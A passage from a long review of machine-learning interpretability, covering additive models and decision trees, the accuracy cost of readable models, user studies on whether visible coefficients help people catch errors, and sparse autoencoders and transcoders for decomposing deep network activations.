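Purification can't settle which model to fit when there is concurvity, because it only gives a unique form to the terms of one fitted model. In the example, the two models agree on every case that can occur and differ only on impossible ones, such as x1 = 0 with x2 = 1.

When two inputs are identical, the training procedure determines how their effect is split between them. With a learning rate of 1, a boosting step gives the whole effect to whichever input comes first. With a learning rate of 0.01, the inputs end up with 50.25% and 49.75% of it, which is why Nori and colleagues can say that a very low learning rate makes the order of the variables irrelevant. But the even split comes from the algorithm, and any other split would fit the data equally well. Error bars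 don't reveal this. Caruana and colleagues base theirs on the variation between resamples, and boosting would split the effect of two identical inputs evenly in every resample, so the bars could be narrow.

The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within a small margin of the best. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A detail of a curve is well supported only if nearly all the models in the set share it. For example, the age curve in the pneumonia model jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and the one at 86 might be an artefact. A version of the model with splines, whose accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression, has a smoother age curve without these jumps. A doctor couldn't tell from the one published curve which jumps the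 data require.

### Decision trees

Lipton's example of a readable node was "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". That description is complete only if the tree tests blood pressure first. Further down, the node contains only patients who also met every condition on the path to it.

The invented flu data from the discussion of linear models show what difference this makes. Both of these trees reproduce all four risks exactly, with the average risk of each intermediate group in brackets:

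```
old?                          vaccinated?
  yes (12%): vaccinated?        yes (8.2%): old?
      yes: 10%                      yes: 10%
      no:  20%                      no:  1%
  no (1.8%): vaccinated?        no (5.6%): old?
      yes: 1%                       yes: 20%
      no:  2%                       no:  2%
```

The tree that starts with age then splits each age group by vaccination, and vaccination lowers the risk in both groups. In the tree that starts with vaccination, the vaccinated group has the higher risk. The usual training method would start with age, because that split reduces the error most, but with other data it could as easily start with the misleading split on vaccination.

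To find out what a tree does with one variable, a reader has to find every node that uses it and trace the path to each. An additive model shows the variable's effect in one curve. However, a tree can represent an interaction between many variables as a simple list of conditions. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels of questions, which gives up to 64 leaves, because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. They also tested a method that searches for a provably optimal small tree. Methods that optimise for such sparse structures took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

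Random forests and boosted trees combine hundreds of trees, and Lou and colleagues considered them nearly impossible to interpret. The number of trees can't be the whole reason, because an explainable boosting machine can have far more and still be readable. With Nori and colleagues' recommended settings of 5,000 passes and 100 outer resamples, a machine for the 46 pneumonia variables could contain 23 million small trees or more. It remains readable because each tree in its curves uses a single variable, so all the trees that use age add up to one curve.

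Lengerich and colleagues apply the same idea to XGBoost. If each tree has one split, the trees add up to an additive model, and a second level of splits adds pairwise terms. Deeper trees add up to tables with more dimensions. With 46 variables, there are 1,035 pairs, 15,180 triples and about 9.4 million sets of six. A forest of deep trees is still a sum of parts, but there are far too many parts, and nobody can plot a six-dimensional table.

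Neural additive models learn the curve for each input variable with a separate small neural network, then add up the networks' outputs. The networks' weights have no evident meaning, so the model fails Lipton's requirement that every parameter have an explanation. But each network has one input and one output, so a plot of one against the other shows everything the network does, and this curve is the natural part to inspect. *BAM* (2026), a proposal for additive models with two-variable terms, cites several successors to neural additive models, including versions that use Gaussian processes. In Billa and colleagues' regression tests, an additive neural network did well, but less well than the explainable boosting machine.

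### What readability costs in accuracy

In a 2019 article, Rudin urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her advice is easier to follow if interpretable models are just as accurate. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) claim that they generally are, even on fixed datasets with fixed measures of success. There is some reason to expect this when the Rashomon set is large, meaning that many different models perform about as well as the best one, because an interpretable model is then more likely to be among them.

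Much of the recent evidence doesn't directly test whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen readable methods on 137 regression datasets and 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, tuning each method separately for each dataset. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best in regression. In classification, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead, but the results of most methods overlapped heavily. The study included no opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable one. Billa and colleagues do cite a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests, but bases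 this on earlier work.

In Lou and colleagues' 2012 tests, additive models, which did not yet have pairwise terms, were less accurate on average than random forests. On eleven real datasets, they measured each method's error relative to that of an additive model with splines. The average was 1.45 for linear and logistic regression, 0.95 for the best additive method and 0.84 for random forests. The additive model lost little accuracy on most of the datasets. Much of the gap in classification came from one dataset, where the task was to decide whether a letter belongs to the first or second half of the alphabet and the inputs mattered mainly in combination. On this dataset, logistic regression was wrong in 27.5% of cases, the additive model in 17.2% and the random forest in 6.2%. Without it, the relative error in classification would be 0.93 for the additive model and 0.89 for the random forest,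 instead of 0.94 and 0.80.

Additive models did better with pairwise terms. The table gives the AUC that Caruana and colleagues reported for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, then those that Nori and colleagues reported on five datasets. Where they tested two boosting programs, the last column gives the better result.

| Dataset | Cases | Additive with pairs | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosting |
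|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 296,724 | 0.783 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.784 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.916 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.870 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Customer churn | 7,043 | 0.851 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.850 |
| Income | 32,561 | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.928 |
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 |

The additive model is never more than 0.006 behind. But Nori and colleagues developed the explainable boosting machine, and they ran every program with its default settings. On the fraud data, LightGBM scored 0.685 and XGBoost 0.981, although both build boosted trees, so the defaults affected the results. The opaque models also date from 2019 or earlier. These figures make Rudin's claim plausible for tables with meaningful columns, but they don't establish it against newer opaque models.

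*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity, with additive models as an intermediate step. It cites a finding by Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining predictive power matters more for some decisions than for others.

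Rudin and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on equal scores. They expect analysts to revise both the data and the model during a project, and a readable model lets them see what to revise. The pneumonia model supports this, since it revealed the asthma effect and the missing heart rates. Neither discovery could have raised its AUC on the original test set, so comparisons on fixed datasets don't measure this benefit.

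They also leave out how much of a model a person can read. The readmission model, which matched boosting, has 4,456 terms. That is too many for anyone to go through, so Caruana and colleagues show the six largest for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, against an average of 9%, a difference of about 4.95 in the log-odds. The six terms shown for that patient, mostly counts of earlier hospital stays, add up to 1.49, so more than two-thirds of the difference comes from terms that the doctor does not see.

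## Whether people understand a model better when they can see its parts

A doctor who can see a model's parts may still misread a curve or look at the wrong one. Studies of whether visible parts help people have measured at least three outcomes: whether people can predict the model's output, which is close to Lipton's simulatability; whether they notice when the model is wrong; and how much they trust it, as stated on a questionnaire or shown by following its advice. Researchers often treat all three as signs of understanding, but someone can predict a model's output almost exactly and still not notice that the output is absurd.

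### House prices with and without the coefficients

The largest test is now several years old. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, describe four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model:

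```
price in $ = 350,000·bathrooms + 1,000·square feet − 260,000
```

Some participants got this model, and others got one with six more input variables, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The larger model had the same intercept and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area. Each model came in two versions, a clear one that displayed the coefficients and a black box that hid them. Everyone saw the values of all eight variables for each apartment. For ordinary apartments, everyone saw the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in how the model looked.

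The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of the four groups given a model and 252 in a group without one. After ten practice apartments, each participant with a model was shown twelve new ones. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments were trick cases with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted a price of $1.19 million. The researchers made up the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models predicted a price of about $1.5 million for it.

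People who saw the two coefficients were much better than the rest at guessing the model's predictions. The published test statistic corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. According to the 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, the widest gap in average guessing error was $129,000, between people who saw two coefficients and people who saw eight. Those who saw two did best, while those who saw eight did worse than even the people who saw none.

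Being able to predict the model hardly changed what people did with it. On the ordinary apartments, the group with the clear two-input model followed the predictions no more closely than the group with the eight-input black box. Every group would have been more accurate if it had copied the model. The groups' errors in estimating prices differed by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average price. People with the clear two-input model reported more confidence in it than people with the eight-input black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't act on that confidence, and the difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

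People who could see the model's coefficients corrected its price for the invented apartment less than people who could not. Those with the clear two-input model estimated $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's figure. For the real apartment that the model mispriced, the clear and black-box groups stayed about equally close to the model's prediction, but the clear groups' estimates were further from the actual price. People without a model estimated that price more accurately than people with one.

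### Why the coefficients got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the opposite, so they ran three more experiments. The table shows how much closer the clear groups stayed to the excessive price of the three-bathroom apartment. The effect sizes are the published test statistics converted into standard deviations.

| Experiment | People compared | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|---|
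| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 2: prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 | <0.001 |
| 3: own estimates before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 4: no warning | 397 | 0.37 | <0.001 |
| 4: warning about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 | 0.996 |

The second experiment ruled out unfamiliarity with New York's prices as the cause. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and the effect disappeared.

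Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. Numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd layout. People may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's output. Those with a black box wrongly assumed the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed low, and that guess may then have lowered their estimate of the price. But the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

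A red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference between people who saw the model's coefficients and people who saw a black box. This fits the idea that people who saw the coefficients had overlooked the layout. It doesn't prove that the coefficients distracted them, because the message drew everyone's attention to the layout and also helped people who saw a black box.

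The effect on error-spotting is modest. The participants were laypeople who earned between $1.00 and $2.50 for the whole task, and they used one kind of model in one domain. The safest conclusion is that showing coefficients does not reliably help such people catch mistakes and can make them worse at it.

### Asking about one variable at a time

Asking people to guess a model's output tests whether they understand the whole model. In a 2020 survey, Virgolin and colleagues, whose formula for readability appears in the discussion of linear models, also tried to measure decomposability. Each respondent answered four questions about a formula's output and four about its behaviour when one variable moves within an interval and the others stay fixed. For instance, they had to say whether the formula stays bounded, or whether it always has a value.

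One question was about the formula 5·√sin(x − 3.14) for x between −1 and 1. Subtracting 3.14 flips the sign of the sine, so for positive x the formula takes the square root of a negative number and has no value. For other x, its value never exceeds 5. The right answer is therefore "bounded but not always defined". People can work this out without calculating any outputs, but they need to know what each operation does to the result of the one before it.

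This comes closer to Lipton's idea than guessing prices does, but because x has no meaning, it tests whether people know how a variable behaves, not what it stands for. Virgolin and colleagues pooled the 2,672 answers to both kinds of question, assuming that the two measured interpretability equally well. Their fitted formula therefore can't show whether a formula that is easy to calculate is also easy to understand by its parts. Every respondent also saw the formula, so the survey doesn't compare visible formulas with hidden ones.

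### Data scientists and additive models

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied professionals rather than crowd workers. They gave eleven data scientists a model that uses 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six worked with the plots of an additive model from InterpretML, and the other five with a boosted-tree model and SHAP, a program that calculates Shapley values.

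The researchers had planted faults in the data. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the true age with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The age plot then had a spike at 38. Only four of the eleven participants questioned the spike, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. One participant wrote that the reason was unclear but the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense".

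Three participants noticed that education appeared in two forms, which split its importance, and one noticed that federal employees appeared under three names. On a scale from 1 to 7, the participants rated their own understanding of the displays at 5.6 on average.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those who used the additive model read its displays more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the task less taxing. But across both tools, only 1.9% could accurately explain the score axis on the single-variable plots, and nearly half did not understand it at all.

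Some participants saw displays with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it just as ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated it above neutral. Those with more machine-learning experience gave lower ratings.

Three of the researchers, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, had helped to develop additive models or the InterpretML library, so they had little reason to make the displays look bad. The results show that data scientists trusted the plots too readily. But everyone in both studies worked with a display, so the results do not show whether the data scientists would have found more or fewer faults without the plots.

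### Studies from 2024 to 2026

Later studies have mostly used different tasks, and they give little reason to revise these findings. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared participants' forecasts of demand for rental bikes when they used a transparent model and when they used a black box. Their average errors did not differ significantly (p = 0.09), and they generally struggled to beat the model in either condition.

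Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, also used bike rentals, but deliberately made the model worse. They trained an explainable boosting machine on so little data that some of its curves were implausible. For example, one had demand rising in high winds. In a pilot with 42 people, the participants' predictions were off by 99 bikes on average and the model's by 121. A chatbot that answered questions about the curves helped no more than a fixed page of questions and answers.

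This pilot usefully scored different outcomes separately. Participants correctly answered 48% of questions about the model's behaviour and 33% of questions about where it was most wrong. The questions had five and six options respectively, so the figures are about 35% and 20% after allowing for guessing. Knowing what a curve does seems to be easier than knowing where it is wrong. But all the participants saw the curves, and the researchers had told them that the model was imperfect and let them practise on sixteen cases, half of which it got badly wrong. That practice and common sense about cycling could account for much of their advantage over the model.

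Asking people whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for such questions. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), participants who received no explanation of a forecasting model reported understanding it best. Explanations led people to adjust the forecasts less, which could mean that they understood the model better or that they deferred to it.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) has similarly ambiguous results. It studied networks that first predict named concepts and then compute their answer from those concepts, so a user can change a concept and see how the answer changes. Expert users made fewer changes over time. They may have learned how the model behaved, but they also said they gave its predictions little weight, so some may have lost interest.

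Accurate information about a model may not make people good at predicting its output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correctly an explanation marked the parts of an input that determined the output. A moderate loss of correctness made people's predictions worse and further losses changed little, but fully correct explanations did not guarantee good predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a language model's explanation of its answer could help when it named a criterion that the model applied again in the next question. If the next question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered, people had no rule to go by. Both studies concern explanations rather than the parts of a model, but a coefficient has the same limitation, because readers need to know which question it can be used to answer.

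### Krishnan's argument against interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2019) that interpretability is poorly defined, and that other means, such as testing, can often serve its purposes.

The house-price experiments support her on both points. People were better at predicting the clear two-input model than its black-box twin, but no better at catching its mistakes. If interpretability were one property, the clear model should have had more of it, and people should have done better at both tasks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that nobody can measure interpretability directly, and propose measuring what people can do with a model instead. This makes the experiments meaningful, but in proposing it they also concede that the general term is of little use. As for other means, the warning about unusual layouts helped people catch errors more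 than the coefficients did. It works just as well with a black box, and a second model trained to flag unusual cases could supply it.

Testing has a limit too, because it reveals an error only if the error lowers the model's score on the test data. The pneumonia model's asthma term would have passed any accuracy test on the hospital's records. In the census data, the researchers had given age 38 only to high earners, so a model that learned the resulting spike would score better on a test set with the same fault. A person who looked at the plot could see that something was wrong, as four of the eleven did.

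The trap apartments are another example. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed them by reading their own model. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the apartment's size, and from this they worked out which layouts it would overprice. Their data contained no apartment on which both models made the same large mistake, so they invented one. The real trap apartment was in the data, but a summary such as "explains 82% of the variance" doesn't draw attention to single cases.

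Testing can reveal a linear model's coefficients without direct access to them, as long as the tester can choose the inputs and see unrounded outputs. Two queries identical except for one bathroom would have revealed the bathroom coefficient, and nine well-chosen queries would recover the whole eight-input model. But the tester would then be reading the model's parts, having reconstructed them from its outputs. This approach also takes more queries when inputs interact, because the tester has to try them in combination.

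Reading and testing also depend on each other. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation should predict what a model will do under new conditions, so that researchers can use it to look for failures that existing evaluations miss. In its example, a translation model may be relying on gender directly or on profession as a proxy for gender. Both interpretations are reproducible, and researchers can determine which one justifies an intervention only by testing the model on unfamiliar inputs for which the two predict different behavior.

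So Krishnan's argument is a stronger objection to showing coefficients to everyone who uses a model than to letting anyone examine them. The participants with clear models saw the same $350,000 coefficient as the researchers, but they were trying to price an apartment, while the researchers were trying to make the model fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first and hiding the model's internals until someone requests them, though they did not test the second idea.

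## Decomposing a deep network's activations

The people who priced apartments had at most eight coefficients to look at, each for a named input variable. A deep network has many layers of neurons between input and output and can have billions of weights, hardly any of which has an obvious meaning. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes decomposability in such a network as understanding it through its neurons, layers and blocks, much as engineers understand a complicated system through its modules, but training doesn't produce modules of that kind.

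Even the inputs to a deep network are hard to interpret one by one. Fan and colleagues point out that a small image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 input variables, and a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432. Each pixel measures brightness at one point, but a coefficient for it would explain little, because the same pixel falls on a dog's ear in one photograph and on the sky in the next. Language models take in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token's contribution likewise depends on the tokens around it.

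Some neurons do have meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions neurons in an image classifier that detect curves, but it found that neurons in large language models seldom correspond to one clean property. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

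Even a neuron with a clear meaning may contribute little to a network's performance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on neurons that respond to French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

### Three learned features in two neurons

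Elhage and colleagues proposed that polysemantic neurons may arise from superposition, in which a network stores more learned features than it has neurons. This works as long as few of the features are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activation across several neurons, and the patterns overlap.

Suppose that a network has to record whether a text is in French, whether it mentions a dog and whether it contains a date, each as 0 or 1, and that it has only two neurons for this. (They skip the usual curve, so their activations can be negative.) It can store the three features like this:

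```
n1 = french − 0.5·dog − 0.5·date
n2 = 0.866·dog − 0.866·date
```

On a graph with n1 and n2 as its axes, the three features point in directions 120 degrees apart. The next layer can read them back with the same numbers and a relu:

```
french = relu(n1)
dog    = relu(−0.5·n1 + 0.866·n2)
date   = relu(−0.5·n1 − 0.866·n2)
```

| Active features | n1 | n2 | French, dog, date as read back |
|---|---|---|---|
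| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.866 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | −0.866 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and dog | 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers that feature perfectly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, the neurons have the same activations as when none is active, so no later layer could respond differently to the two cases.

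These errors add little to the average error if the features are rarely active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.03% of inputs. The average squared error is then about 65 times smaller than if the network stored two features exactly and always guessed the average for the third. The advantage disappears once each feature is active on a third of inputs.

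Neither neuron has a meaning of its own. Ablating n2 would leave French text unaffected but make dogs and dates indistinguishable, with each read back as 0.25 dog and 0.25 date. That finding would be correct, but the network's concepts correspond to directions, and it doesn't use "dogs and dates" as a concept.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

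It is harder to show that large networks do the same, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over. A polysemantic neuron isn't enough evidence because, as Shi and colleagues point out, two features can be at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, which makes both neurons respond to both features. They also describe a study of language models in which single neurons responded to a compound word and to unrelated phrases, while a sum of three neurons picked out the compound almost perfectly. This is what we would expect from superposition, but the study did not try to show that the network had more features than neurons.

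### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

In the example, the directions were known from the start. In a trained network, researchers have to infer them from activations. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version:

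```
z    = relu(W_enc·(x − b_pre) + b_enc)      encoder
x'   = W_dec·z + b_pre                      decoder
loss = |x − x'|² + λ·(z1 + z2 + … + zn)
```

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record its activations x at one depth, for every token. In a language model, this is usually the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.
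2. Let the encoder turn x into a code z. The code has many more entries, called latents, than x has numbers, but most of them should be zero for any one token.
3. Let the decoder rebuild the activations. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the reconstruction x' adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their values. The full set of directions is the dictionary.
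4. Adjust all the weights by gradient descent to lower the loss. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises a code with many or large active latents. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between them.
5. Collect the texts on which each latent is most active, and look for a description that fits them.

An autoencoder with three latents could use the directions from the example for both encoding and decoding. A text that only mentions a dog then gets the code (0, 1, 0) and a perfect reconstruction, so the loss is λ. A French text about a dog gets (0.5, 0.5, 0), which rebuilds only half of the activations, and the loss is 0.25 + λ.

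The penalty also makes the autoencoder reconstruct every active feature too weakly. If a latent's correct value is 1, a value of z contributes (1 − z)² + λz to the loss, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, training therefore settles on 0.9. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each token, a method called TopK. Without precautions, up to 90% of latents died, meaning they stopped responding to anything. With precautions, only 7% died in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and which they trained on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4.

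One person spending a minute on each latent would need more than 130 working years to describe 16 million. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions, and score each description by how well a model can use it to predict when the latent is active. These scores can mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" still scored highly.

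### From activations to computations

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes later activations from earlier ones. If one autoencoder has a latent for dogs before a layer of neurons, and another has a latent for animals after it, the dog latent affects the animal latent through the layer's polysemantic neurons, so its influence varies with the input.

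A transcoder gets around this by imitating the layer. It has the same form as an autoencoder, but its training target is the layer's output:

```
z = relu(U·h + b)
layer's output ≈ D·z + c
```

Here h is the layer's input. Since layers add their outputs to the residual stream, the direct contribution of latent i in one transcoder to latent j in a later one is a simple product:

```
contribution = z_i × (D_i · u_j)
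```

D_i is the direction that latent i adds to the stream, and u_j is the row of encoder weights that latent j applies to the stream. If their dot product is 0.3 and latent i has the value 2, latent i adds 0.6 to the sum that goes into latent j's relu. The 0.3 depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input, like a coefficient in a linear model. But it describes the network only as far as the transcoders imitate its layers well. Shi and colleagues add that the formula applies when latent j is already active, so it can't show that latent i activated it.

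In 2025, Anthropic's researchers built attribution graphs from such products. According to Shi and colleagues, the researchers used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent takes its input at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and every later one. An attribution graph explains the response to a single prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs, and its arrows are the contributions between them. The method freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values for that prompt. It also adds an error node at every token and layer, containing whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. These error nodes make the graph's output match the original exactly, however bad the transcoders are, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which a decomposition matches what the network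 computes.

Marks and colleagues had used a related kind of graph, with autoencoder latents as nodes, to study how a small language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. This is the best argument for replacing neurons with latents, since a person can examine 100 parts. However, Shi and colleagues note that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness score of only 0.21. Removing the error nodes, which can't be interpreted, from the residual stream also severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable latents were not sufficient on their own.

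The parts can also be too fine to reveal a general rule. Lindsey and colleagues discuss an addition example in which each sum has its own latent, like an entry in a lookup table. A graph built from such latents would show which one the model used for a given sum, but no single latent would correspond to adding.

### How much the replacement loses

Gao and colleagues tested their largest autoencoder by replacing GPT-4's activations at one depth, five-sixths of the way through the network, with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Another common measure compares the reconstruction with setting all the activations at that depth to zero. The reconstruction avoids 98.2% of the loss that zeroing would add. Gao and colleagues prefer the first measure because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even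 a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

Later studies measure the loss in other ways. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. It gives the share of the variation in the activations that a dictionary with n latents fails to reproduce:

```
unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317)
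```

By this formula, the share falls from 31% with 16,000 latents to 22% with a million, and never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary. That limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone measured, and it might come from the training method rather than the network.

The relevant figure for an attribution graph is the share of the tokens' influence on the output that avoids error nodes. In an 18-layer model, this share was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents and 37% with separate transcoders of the same total size. Much of the improvement seems to come from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. If every step carried the same risk of meeting an error node, the chance of avoiding one would be about 81% per step with the cross-layer transcoder and 76% with the separate ones. A measure based on single arrows instead of whole paths also improved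 only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80.

Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This was their own judgement, and they called it difficult to quantify. An inspector who needs an explanation of one particular output will therefore probably not get a good one, even if the published examples are convincing.

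### Dictionaries that disagree

A good reconstruction does not show that the latents are the network's own parts. If they were, a larger dictionary should add missing features and leave the others unchanged. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) first tested this by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Adding those with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary lowered the squared error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained a new autoencoder on the latent directions of an existing one with 49,152 latents. The new autoencoder's dictionary of 2,304 directions reproduced 55% of the variation among the original directions, using about four for each latent. Many latents in the large dictionary were therefore combinations of simpler ones.

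The loss function encourages such combinations. In the three-feature example, a French text about a dog gives the two neurons the values 0.5 and 0.866. A fourth latent with that direction, "French text about dogs", could reconstruct these activations perfectly with a penalty of λ, while separate latents for French and for dogs, both at full strength, would incur a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favors adding the fourth latent, even though the example has only three features. Features also split when the data have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe data with only two underlying clusters, on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

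The same saving can make a latent's description wrong. In a dictionary for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to stand for words beginning with S, but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate latent for "short" had absorbed the first-letter information. When the researchers ablated that latent, the score of the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while ablating any other latent changed it by at most 0.5. Someone who looked only at the texts that most activated the first latent would see S-words every time and miss the exception. A newer design, which forces small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, cut the rate of absorption in one test from 0.49 to 0.05, but explained two percentage points less of the variation.

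The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders were more sensitive to the seed than those with the older penalty. Leask and colleagues found a close match for 94% of latents between two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each. Those dictionaries are more than forty times smaller, which may explain much of the difference, since a small dictionary probably has room only for common features.

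The disagreement may be less serious than it looks. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, the latents that recurred across seeds carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. They also tended to lie in the same subspace across runs, although their directions within it changed. Similarly, in the earlier linear model with two thermometers, the data fixed the sum of the thermometers' coefficients but not how to divide it between them.

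This defence changes the parts from individual latents to subspaces. If only the subspace is stable, two inspectors can agree on which subspace of the activations holds some information and still list different concepts in it. Paulo and Belrose accept this, and recommend treating a set of latents as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

### Readable features without training

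A latent's readability is weak evidence that it stands for a concept the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports that automated scores for descriptions of latents fail to separate trained language models from models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so a high score can't show that a latent stands for a learned one.

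In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest on a real model's activations. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Two popular designs reproduced about 67% of the variation but recovered only three of the directions. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting, so the failure isn't inherent in the method. But nobody knows the right directions for real activations, so researchers can't check whether an autoencoder has recovered them.

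People are fooled as easily as language models. Shi and colleagues recall a study in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one coordinate of BERT, an older language model. They found one in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. Sentences with similar activations resemble each other, whichever direction is used to select them.

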